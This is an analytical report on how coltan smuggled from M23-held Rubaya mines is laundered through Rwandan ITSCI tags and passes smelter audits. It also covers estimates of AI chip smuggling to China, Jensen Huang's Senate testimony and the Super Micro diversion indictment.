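During a year-long investigation, Global Witness researchers spoke to more than 70 people, compared customs and trade data from several sources, and travelled towards Goma with a smuggler. According to the group's summary in allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), motorbikes and cars take the coltan from Rubaya to Goma, where much of it now passes through the main border crossing in front of Rwandan officials. Traders then take it to Kigali, often mixed with Rwandan ore.

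Four traders who sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that it received ITSCI tags. They and another smuggler described several ways of getting them:

- The exporter puts tags on the bags in Kigali, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan", as one smuggler put it.
- A smuggler telephones the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs.
- A trader collects tags at Kibumba, a border town on the Congolese side.

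In at least two cases, the buyers applied the tags themselves, although that is the RMB officials' job. All of these methods use genuine, intact tags on ore that did not come from the mine in the logbook.

Seven companies exported almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness says it has direct evidence that at least five of them bought coltan from Rubaya. Its evidence on one exporter, Kanzamin, comes from four traders and an employee who said the company bought Rubaya coltan. Global Witness was also told that Kanzamin had a small laboratory in Rubaya for testing ore. Kanzamin did not reply to Global Witness. The owner of another exporter, Boss Mining Solution, had told Reuters that it had "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya".

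Researchers also posed as a trader from Rubaya and offered coltan to two companies. Both were interested and offered help with the border crossing. This shows that the companies were willing to buy smuggled ore, though not that they had bought any.

The traders' accounts are fairly convincing because they are specific and traders gain little by confessing to a crime. But the traders are anonymous, and nobody outside Global Witness can question them. Four people's accounts also can't show how much of the smuggled coltan gets tagged. Global Witness writes that smugglers use ITSCI to launder "a large share" of it, but the interviews show only that laundering happens and that several traders find it easy.

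If 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya had all received ITSCI tags, they would have filled 2,400 fifty-kilogram bags a month. ITSCI recorded 2,354 tonnes of coltan exports from Rwanda in 2024, or about 3,900 such bags a month, so roughly 61 per cent of the tagged coltan would have had to come from Rubaya. That isn't impossible, but it would mean that Rwandan mines were producing far less than their logbooks showed.

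### ITSCI's reply

ITSCI answered that Global Witness had presented little new evidence and had relied heavily on its own 2022 report, some of whose material dated from the early 2010s. It denied that Rwandan officials can get unlimited tags. ITSCI distributes tags every two weeks, based on what each mine could plausibly produce. It had also heard that tags from other schemes might be available in unlimited amounts, but gave no evidence. The smuggler who said he could get as many tags as he needed may have needed only a few dozen, which an official could collect from mines that hadn't used their allocation.

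ITSCI also said that by June 2026 it had suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named and one that Global Witness did not, and had opened high-level incidents against three more. For 2025, it reported 184 incidents involving implausible production or misused tags, 44 of them at the highest level. Global Witness gives 70 for the same year, citing a letter that ITSCI sent in January 2026, so the figure of 184 may use a wider category or include late reports. As with counterfeit parts, a high number of reports could mean more fraud or more people looking for it.

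Global Witness counted six coltan exporters that had been suspended or expelled since 2024. ITSCI reinstated one of them after three months and another after a few days. Global Witness asked why ITSCI had lifted the three-month suspension and received no answer.

ITSCI's best point is that Global Witness did not identify a single shipment that financed the conflict. The evidence connects traders to companies, and a company that bought some coltan from Rubaya may also have exported plenty of legitimate Rwandan ore. But outsiders would struggle to show that a particular bag was laundered, because they would need its tag number, the mine in the logbook and that mine's real output. Global Witness asked ITSCI for detailed data on mines and transactions, and ITSCI refused, citing confidentiality. ITSCI says correctly that the OECD's guidance protects commercial information, but it is a little unfair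 to withhold the data and then fault critics for not having the proof.

ITSCI also doubted the UN estimate because the coltan it recorded had increased by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Its half-yearly figures strengthen this argument. ITSCI recorded 1,225 tonnes from January to June 2024, which leaves 1,129 tonnes for July to December, so tagged exports fell slightly when smuggling from M23's mines should have been fully under way. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before M23 took the mines. If so, new smuggled ore may have replaced old smuggled ore without changing the total. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that an extra 120 tonnes a month went through ITSCI.

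### Whether to stop buying from Rwanda

Global Witness advises companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they thoroughly check its origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this "blanket disengagement" and says it contradicts the OECD's guidance to stay and reduce risks where possible. Rwanda does have its own coltan mines, so a boycott would take income from people who have nothing to do with M23. ITSCI itself withdrew from every area under M23's control, because no company can reduce the risk of paying an armed group that controls the road.

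Global Witness's advice stops short of a complete boycott because it allows an exception, but few buyers could meet the condition at present. Apple has gone further. It told Global Witness that it had instructed suppliers to have their smelters suspend purchases of 3T minerals and gold from both Congo and Rwanda, because it was concerned that industry schemes could no longer do the necessary checks.

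Amnesty International also wants all companies to stop buying until Rwanda proves that it no longer accepts trafficked minerals. Its statement, published by allAfrica as *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026), documents 18 killings of miners at Rubaya and a gold mine, as well as forced labour. Continuing to buy may help pay for the abuse of miners in Congo, but stopping would hurt miners in Rwanda.

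### The missing 1,226 tonnes

Importing countries record how much tantalum ore they receive from Rwanda, so their figures can be compared with ITSCI's. The table uses the figures ITSCI published in February 2026, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the changes ITSCI gives. The official export figures are from Rwanda's central bank, as Global Witness reports them.

| Tonnes of tantalum ore | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
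|---|---|---|---|
| Exports traced by ITSCI | 2,058 | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Rwanda's official exports | 2,070 | 2,384 | 2,743 |
| World imports from Rwanda | 1,929 | 2,909 | 3,264 |
| Imports minus ITSCI exports | −129 | 555 | 1,226 |

In 2025, the calculation is:

3,264 − 2,038 = 1,226 tonnes, and 1,226 ÷ 3,264 ≈ 38 per cent

So about 38 per cent of the tantalum ore that other countries imported from Rwanda was outside ITSCI's records. Rwanda officially exported about 705 tonnes of this ore without ITSCI tags, and another 521 tonnes appeared in the importers' figures but not in Rwanda's. This split is approximate, because a later ITSCI statement implies official exports of about 2,600 tonnes, which would make the two amounts roughly 560 and 670 tonnes.

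The 705 tonnes could be lawful, since exporters may use other tracing schemes. The 521 tonnes are more suspicious, because when a country's customers record more imports than it records exports, some goods may have been smuggled out. But there are innocent explanations too. Ore can wait in a warehouse for months, so a shipment that left in 2024 may count as an import in 2025. Customs officers also misclassify goods.

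These errors can be large. In November 2025, ITSCI reported imports of 3,839 tonnes for January to June. It then asked about some of the larger figures, and one country corrected its imports for a single month. The total for the whole year is now 3,264 tonnes, which is 575 less than the earlier figure for six months. Taken literally, the 2023 figures are also impossible, because they show that ITSCI traced 129 tonnes more than the whole world imported.

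The gap doesn't show where any of the ore was mined. Congolese ore could be in the 1,226 tonnes outside ITSCI, in the 2,038 tonnes inside it, or both. ITSCI argues that the growth in Rwanda's exports in 2025 "cannot be attributed" to its supply chains, because its own total fell. This is right about the growth, but ITSCI's total would count any laundered bags along with the legitimate ones. The total also fell partly because ITSCI withheld tags from companies that used several schemes at once.

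The 2024 figures are harder for ITSCI to dismiss. Its tags covered almost 99 per cent of Rwanda's official coltan exports that year, so if smuggled ore from Rubaya left through official channels in any quantity, nearly all of it must have had ITSCI tags. The 525-tonne difference between imports and official exports suggests that some smuggled ore left unofficially. Global Witness thinks the ore left by both routes, which seems the most likely reading.

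### A chemical test for origin

Until ore is smelted, its chemistry can indicate which mine it came from. Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources developed a test called the *analytical fingerprint*, in which a laboratory compares the chemistry of a sample with that of reference samples from known mines. If a bag's tag gives a Rwandan mine but the ore chemically resembles Rubaya's, the tag is probably false.

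The test needs good reference samples. It is harder when ore from different sources has been mixed, although a laboratory that examines individual grains may be able to identify more than one source. Unlike a tag, the fingerprint can't be moved to another bag and doesn't depend on an official's honesty.

Global Witness says that the fingerprint, which cost millions of dollars to develop, "has never been applied for its purpose". An expert involved in the matter told Global Witness that Rwanda had repeatedly refused to use it. Rwanda questioned its reliability, although Global Witness says that specialists broadly accept it as precise. Rwanda's objection would be easy to test by sending the laboratory unlabelled samples from mines on both sides of the border and counting how many it identified correctly.

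Companies already cite such tests to defend themselves. The trading company Halcyon and the exporter SOGECOM both referred to "geo-fingerprinting" when they denied buying ore from Rubaya in 2023. Traxys, a Luxembourg trader, said the minerals it had bought in Rwanda differed from Congolese ones. These defences may be fair, but a company that commissions its own test can choose the samples, as the Chinese supplier did with L-3's memory chips.

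Even an ordinary assay can suggest that a tag is wrong. Global Witness saw one laboratory result with a tantalum grade of over 41 per cent, much higher than is usual for Rwandan coltan. The laboratory said it could not comment. The result would have been a good reason to check the tag again, though it doesn't prove that the ore was Congolese.

### Suspended exporters find another scheme

A Rwandan exporter that loses its ITSCI tags can apply to a competitor. The main one is Better Mining, run by the company SLR Consulting, which expanded in Rwanda in 2025. Global Witness traced three exporters that ITSCI had suspended:

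- Space Mining began working with Better Mining in March 2025, seven months before ITSCI suspended it. Two traders said that they sold it coltan from Rubaya during that period.
- Philbert Trading Minerals joined Better Mining in November 2025, the same month that ITSCI suspended it.
- Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025. A new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, then began selling to three of its former customers. The two companies gave the same address in corporate documents, and the new one began working with Better Mining that April.

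None of these companies replied to Global Witness. Better Mining denied tagging any coltan connected to the conflict. It said that it evaluates companies before they join, monitors them in the field, controls how tags are issued and has outside auditors. It also said that it had not given any tags to Sunrise itself and had not yet decided whether to admit the company. Better Mining doesn't publish a list of its members or the risks it finds, so outsiders know less about it than about ITSCI.

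Competition could improve tracing if buyers preferred the stricter scheme, but the exporter chooses the scheme at the mine, and one with something to hide will prefer the more lenient scheme. ITSCI also depends on a levy on each tonne, so it loses income whenever it suspends an exporter. A monopoly has problems too, and Global Witness had earlier accused ITSCI of using unfair means to keep Better Mining out, which ITSCI denied.

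ITSCI also noticed a problem with companies that belong to two schemes. If a mine can plausibly produce seven bags and each scheme gives it seven tags, the mine can send out 14 bags without looking suspicious to either. ITSCI stopped giving tags to several such companies until they agreed on better controls. To solve the problem properly, the schemes would have to share their records and a list of suspended exporters, so that a company could not escape a suspension by switching to the other scheme's tags. Some companies have now started tracing their own minerals, probably with even less independent oversight.

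### When officials take part

ITSCI relies on state officials on the assumption that they have less to gain from a false tag than the people who sell the ore. That assumption fails if the state profits from smuggling. Rwanda levies a 5 per cent tax on mineral exports, and coltan has been its second-largest export earner since 2023. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes M23 as a "proxy for the Rwandan state" whose advances seem to follow minerals and trade routes.

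Global Witness found no case of Rwandan officials confiscating smuggled coltan in two years. It also reports that officials recorded coltan as it arrived from Congo. If that is true, Rwanda has a more accurate record of the trade than ITSCI does, but does not share it.

UN experts also accused Rwandan authorities of inflating production figures to hide the smuggling. Bloomberg reported in *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* that the Rwanda Development Board claimed an annual output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T ores. The experts said that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records contradicted this claim. Rwanda's official 3T exports reached 13,295 tonnes in 2025, which is higher than even the board's figure. However, the export total may include tin metal, and the two figures may cover different years.

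Rwanda denies backing M23. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said that the UN experts misrepresented its security concerns, and that Rwanda has a regulated mining sector and the infrastructure to process and certify minerals. But the government has not published production figures for individual mines, which would let outsiders check this. It also opposed a regional inquiry into the smuggling. According to the UN Group of Experts' *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), ministers from the region endorsed the inquiry in May 2025 and reaffirmed it over Rwanda's objections in July, and it was formally established in August.

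Better tags would not solve this problem. If an official is willing to put a Rwandan tag on a Congolese bag, a tag that nobody can copy or remove only makes the false label last longer, as with the plant DNA on laundered chips. A plausibility check is better, but it also fails if officials exaggerate what the mines produce. The most useful evidence comes from sources the officials don't control, such as the chemistry of the ore and other countries' import records.

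## Audits of the smelters through which the minerals pass

Smelting destroys the chemical evidence of where ore came from. A tantalum smelter treats coltan with acid and high heat, and usually mixes ore from different places, so nobody can afterwards distinguish tantalum mined in Rubaya from tantalum mined in Australia. MSA, a manufacturer that buys parts containing these metals, told the SEC that nobody can determine the metals' origin with any certainty after smelting.

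There are also few smelters. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Why focus on smelters/refiners as the key point in the supply chain?* compares the supply chain to an hourglass, with many mines and traders at one end, many manufacturers at the other and the smelters at the neck. Global Witness found that eight smelters processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Manufacturers can realistically have eight smelters audited, but not every mine.

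The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), a membership organisation of more than 500 companies, runs the main audit, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. *The Responsible Minerals Initiative* (Gabos 2026), a presentation by one of RMI's managers, explains that manufacturers together have enough buying power to influence smelters, but less influence further up the supply chain. A single drill maker can't put pressure on a smelter, but hundreds of companies can if they all prefer audited tantalum.

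### What an auditor checks

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) approves the independent audit firms and monitors their work. Before the visit, the smelter undergoes a preliminary check and training, and a confidentiality agreement is put in place. The auditor then walks through the plant, reads documents, interviews managers and picks a sample of transactions to examine. According to the *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter, and follow them back to the mine. They rely on records for this because they visit the smelter, not the mine.

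If the ore comes from a conflict-affected or high-risk area, the smelter has to do more. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Upstream Mechanism Recognition Update* (2022) lists four things that it must show the auditor:

- background checks on the companies that handled the ore
- an assessment of the risks in the supply chain, and what the smelter did about them
- on-the-ground assessments of the sites
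- records tracing the ore from the mine to the exporter or smelter.

The smelter can gather this evidence itself or get it from a scheme such as ITSCI. Visiting mines in eastern Congo is expensive, so RMI offsets some smelters' costs from a fund to which companies contribute voluntarily.

Which areas count as high-risk matters a lot, and the smelter decides first. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025), RMI has no list of its own. Each smelter develops a method for identifying such areas, and the auditor judges whether the method works.

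After the visit, the auditor's report goes through three rounds of quality review. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) puts a smelter that passes on a public list of "conformant" facilities and publishes a summary. A smelter that fails gets a corrective action plan, free technical help and sometimes extra time. Samsung describes the audits as annual. According to RMI's *Facilities Lists*, a smelter keeps its status while a new assessment is under way.

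A pass means that the smelter met the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) standard at the time of the audit, which RMI's *Further information about RMAP conformance* calls a "snapshot in time". The standard mostly covers how the smelter finds and manages risks. The auditor also verifies the country of origin, but relies mainly on the smelter's records. A pass therefore does not certify that the tantalum is conflict-free, although many buyers treat it as if it did.

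### Eight smelters, eight passes

Six of the eight smelters that process Rwandan coltan are in China, one is in Kazakhstan and one is in Thailand. RMI's auditors assessed all of them in 2024 and 2025, and all passed. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period since M23 captured the Rubaya mines. Global Witness believes that at least four of the smelters have probably processed coltan from Rubaya that is connected to the war:

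| Smelter | Suspected supply route | Evidence about the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Jiujiang Tanbre, China | African Panther Resources, through the trader Traxys; also Sunrise Metal Company | Five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther |
| Ningxia Orient (OTIC), China | Sunrise | Sunrise offered to buy Rubaya coltan from an undercover researcher |
| Jiujiang Jinxin, China | Boss Mining Solution, through the trader Novacore; also Sunrise | UN experts and a trader said that Boss bought Rubaya coltan |
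| Ulba, Kazakhstan | East Rise Corporation | The US Treasury sanctioned East Rise for trading conflict minerals |

The case against Tanbre is the strongest. Traxys shipped it coltan in August and September 2024, after M23 had taken the mines and while Traxys was buying from African Panther. But Global Witness says only that Traxys "possibly" bought those shipments in Rwanda, and Traxys denies that any of its Rwandan coltan came from Congo.

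The case against OTIC is weaker than it sounds. Global Witness states as fact that OTIC "has sourced conflict coltan" from Sunrise, and it lists Sunrise among the five big exporters it has direct evidence against. But its detailed account of Sunrise describes only the offer to the undercover researcher and some ITSCI incidents, with no completed purchase from Rubaya, and elsewhere Global Witness says it suspects Sunrise of having bought conflict minerals.

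For some smelters, the dates also matter. Ulba admits buying from East Rise but says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024, a month after M23 captured the mines. If so, most of any Rubaya coltan it received would have left the mines before M23 took them, when other armed groups were raiding the area. Taniobis, the smelter in Thailand, says it stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023, so its later audit pass may have been correct.

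Global Witness thinks three smelters (Tanbre, Jinxin and Ulba) bought suspect coltan during the period their auditors examined. The eight passes are not in doubt, but the evidence that auditors missed something is circumstantial and mainly concerns these three.

The public audit reports on Jinxin and a second Chinese smelter, Ximei Resources, indicate that neither buys from high-risk areas. But trade data, which don't depend on anonymous traders, show both buying coltan from Rwanda during the assessment period. RMI says the delay between mining and delivery may explain the discrepancy. A smelter that classifies its sources as low-risk doesn't have to produce the four kinds of evidence, so the auditor has less to examine if a high-risk source is misclassified.

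### How a false entry survives an audit

When an official puts a Rwandan tag on a bag of coltan from Rubaya, the logbook lists a Rwandan mine as the source. The exporter copies the mine's name into its shipping papers, the trader passes them on and the smelter files them. If an auditor picks this shipment, the tag number, weight and mine will match in every document because they all come from the same false logbook entry.

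Examining a thousand shipments instead of ten doesn't solve this problem. A larger sample makes the auditor more likely to find a missing invoice, an unchecked supplier or a weight that changes between the port and the plant, any of which could expose a careless smelter. But a smelter with flawless records can still be buying smuggled ore, and may not know it.

RMI requires smelters that buy from high-risk areas to check whether a mine is selling more ore than it could produce, and auditors review their work. But according to Global Witness, smelters and auditors usually don't know which other smelters buy from the same mine, or how much. If a mine can produce 10 tonnes a year and three smelters each buy 8 tonnes attributed to it that year, each auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, even though at least 14 of the 24 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

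RMI is better placed than any single auditor to add up these purchases because its programme covers all eight smelters, but confidentiality might hinder this. Global Witness wants the audits to include chemical fingerprinting and enough data for this calculation.

### The audit as its own defence

RMI replied on the day Global Witness published its report. It said the investigators had relied on isolated shipping data, which can't show where ore came from, when miners extracted it or how long it sat in a warehouse. It told Global Witness that at least one shipment had spent more than 12 months in storage before reaching the smelter, so auditors might not review some shipments from 2024 and 2025 until 2026. RMI declined to tell Global Witness which shipment this was, citing confidentiality.

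The delay is a fair objection, and it may clear some auditors of having missed a particular shipment. But if ore can take over a year to arrive and the auditor examines the purchase later still, a pass in 2025 gives a company that relies on the list little information about what armed groups were earning that year.

RMI also called it "unfounded" to claim that its audits can't ensure that smelters are conflict-free, but added that it had worked hard to explain the audits' limitations. It is hard to see how the audits could ensure this without some independent check on the mine. Using broader trade data would be a start, and RMI says it has begun discussing how to do so.

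OTIC, Tanbre and Jinxin denied buying conflict coltan and said their due diligence followed the OECD's guidance. Ulba argued that its continued presence on RMI's list "indicates the proper functioning" of its system. Samsung, whose subsidiaries in the Philippines received shipments from OTIC, said it had reviewed the matter and found no concerns, and also cited the audit. Ulba's appeal to the list and Samsung's appeal to the audit are circular, because Global Witness was asking whether the audits had missed something.

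In October 2025, the European Commission recognised RMI's audit programme under the EU's conflict minerals law, although it had found in January 2022 that the programme did not meet all the criteria. Recognition covers only smelters and refiners that import minerals into the EU, and these companies remain responsible for their own due diligence. The Commission had sent RMI its draft assessment in March 2023, and the OECD's secretariat gave its opinion that June, so much of the review took place before M23 captured Rubaya.

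### RMI stops recognising tagging schemes

RMI used to publish a list of mine-level schemes that smelters could rely on for at least part of their evidence. It removed ITSCI from it in October 2022, after ITSCI's recognition expired and it did not accept invitations to reapply. From July 2023, a smelter that used ITSCI and had no direct evidence on the four points was supposed to fail its audit.

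A year later, the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence* announced that RMI would not consider ITSCI again for at least another year. RMI's reasons included that ITSCI had not accepted all the terms and had said little about how it was managing the spread of armed groups, and that the latest independent assessment of ITSCI had not included visits to high-risk Congolese mines. ITSCI (2024) answered that it had paused the process itself in December 2023 because it could not get a clear explanation of how RMI's terms fitted its published procedure.

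All eight smelters were ITSCI members, and they still passed their audits in 2024 and 2025. RMI's rules allowed a smelter to use data from an unrecognised scheme if the smelter validated the data and filled the gaps. ITSCI's loss of recognition therefore made more work for smelters, but it did not keep ITSCI's records out of the audits.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) no longer recognises any of these schemes. From January 2027, its *RMI Interoperability Framework* will formally require each smelter to evaluate any scheme it uses, write down the gaps and show how it is closing them.

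The change has some merit, since a place on RMI's list never proved that a scheme worked. Better Mining had full recognition, and traders told Global Witness that they sold Rubaya coltan to companies working with the scheme. But smelters will now judge the schemes that vouch for ore they want to buy. A scheme can even fill in its own evaluation form and send it to the smelter, which is supposed to check the answers critically. The auditor will have to determine whether the smelter did so or just copied the answers.

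Tin smelters can also choose between audits. The International Tin Association reports that RMI stopped using their joint criteria on 1 January 2026, and the association still offers its own assessment. This choice creates the same risk as competing tagging schemes.

### From tantalum powder to a laptop

Smelters turn coltan into products such as tantalum powder and wire, much of which goes into capacitors. About five companies dominate the market for tantalum capacitors: Kemet, Kyocera AVX, Vishay, Panasonic and Hongda. Trade data connect OTIC directly to Philippine subsidiaries of Panasonic and Samsung.

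Global Witness infers other connections from geography. Vishay has an important factory in Israel, and Israel's tantalum imports from China came from Ningxia province, where OTIC is based. Kyocera AVX's factory in El Salvador probably receives tantalum from Guangdong, where Ximei is based. The El Salvador link is little evidence that Kyocera AVX uses tantalum from Rubaya, because Ximei is not one of the four smelters that Global Witness connects to the mines there.

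Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone, Toyota, Sony, Nvidia, Honda, LG Display and Ericsson have reported smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness suspects of buying Rubaya coltan. Apple listed the Ulba smelter for 2023, then stopped naming smelters in its 2024 report to the SEC. Demand is likely to grow, since AI servers also use tantalum capacitors to regulate their power, as Global Witness noted in a September article on allAfrica (2026).

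Such lists normally cover a whole company. For example, Nikon's *List of 3TG Smelters and Cobalt Refiners* (2026) gives the metal, country and audit status of smelters that its survey identified, but does not link them to particular cameras. A brand may have a suspect smelter on its list because of one component in one product.

Mixing at the smelter makes the link to a single product even less certain. If 5 per cent of a smelter's ore came from Rubaya and the smelter mixed it all thoroughly, nearly every capacitor made from its tantalum would contain a little from Rubaya. If it processed the ore in separate batches, most capacitors would contain none and a few would contain a lot. Global Witness writes in one place that conflict coltan "may have found its way" to these brands and in another that it "ends up" in everyday goods. The evidence supports the first wording and gives these companies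 good reason to question their suppliers, but it doesn't show that any particular phone or laptop contains tantalum from Rubaya.

Toyota and Sony told Global Witness about their policies and supplier checks. Ericsson said the smelters were conformant and that it would review the cases. Nvidia, Microsoft, Vodafone and LG Display did not reply. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *DRC/Rwanda* records that Microsoft, LG Display, Honda and Apple did not answer a later request.

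Amazon (2026) responded in July that it was asking suppliers associated with the named smelters for additional due diligence. It generally doesn't buy from smelters, so it has to pass its questions up the supply chain. The easiest document for a supplier to send in reply is the smelter's latest audit result.

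## How AI chips are diverted, and what a registry would record

Amazon can question its suppliers about tantalum because they want its next order, whereas Nvidia has to question customers who have already received their GPUs and may have resold them.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design most of the AI chips that companies can buy. Contract factories called foundries make the chips, mostly in Taiwan. A server maker then fits several chips into each server. It may sell the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to the company that will use them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. American investigators also find it harder to notice or stop a diversion when the chip was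 made abroad.

Nvidia knows which companies it sold its chips to. The server maker knows which chips it put into each server and who ordered it. The distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller knows its customer, but if neither tells Nvidia, Nvidia can trace the chips only as far as the distributor.

The paper trail can also be misleading even when it looks complete. A company may say that it will use the servers itself and then ship them to China, so every invoice is accurate but the stated use is false. Or the company may keep the servers and rent them over the internet to a Chinese customer. American rules generally permit this, with some restrictions on who the customer is and what it does, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) excludes rented chips from its count of smuggled chips.

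Nvidia sometimes visits a customer. Epoch AI cites a press account of a broker, "William", who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site, but they were there to check that the equipment was properly installed.

### How many chips have reached China

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. Many of these chips are more powerful than an H100, so Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, a little less than Meta's Prometheus data centre had by late May 2026. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

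Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the public allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The cases of Super Micro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, make up 89 per cent of that computing power. The Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but the gap between the two counts doesn't show where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

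Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up to allow for smuggling that nobody had discovered. In simplified form:

total smuggled = (known chips that really reached China) ÷ (share of smuggling that becomes known)

Suppose the known cases include 130,000 H100 equivalents that reached China. If a quarter of smuggling becomes known, the total smuggled is 520,000, close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI's full model gives by this method. If 80 per cent becomes known, the total is about 160,000, and if 10 per cent does, it is 1.3 million.

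Nobody has measured that share. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 per cent, partly because research put detection rates at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It gives the likely range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It argues that investigators should detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to smugglers who have never been caught.

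The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI took its main ranges for 2024, 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It then added about a fifth for chips that go straight to their users. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents, and the published estimate of 660,000 combines the results of both methods.

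CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the figure could range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The sellers' advertisements it reviewed implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise goods they don't have, as GAO found when 40 vendors offered to supply part numbers that Senate staff had invented.

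The table gives median estimates of the number of smuggled chips, with the 90 per cent range in brackets. The estimate in the middle row is by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

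The three estimates overlap a lot, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so a mistake by CNAS about the number of sellers would affect all three.

Feldgoise says the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI does not treat the sum of the allegations as a minimum or a maximum, because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have arrived. It still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

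### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He added that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. A smuggler could not carry a system that heavy in a suitcase but could still ship it through a freight company.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, changed his position on chip smuggling when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never before acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits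 Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both statements can be true, because Nvidia can lawfully sell to a permitted buyer who then breaks the law. In her opening statement, before Huang testified, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

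In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. A seller that asked its customers few questions could truthfully say the same, because the statement covers only what Nvidia believed. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and Nvidia would keep investigating. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which gives them a reason to want more than his own judgement of the company.

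Huang told the committee that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert Super Micro's servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The prosecutors summarise the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

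According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in South-East Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked to hide their contents and shipped to China. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the real user.

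The $2.5 billion that news reports usually give for this smuggling scheme is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that most of the servers went there overall. Epoch AI therefore models the diverted servers as worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

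Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

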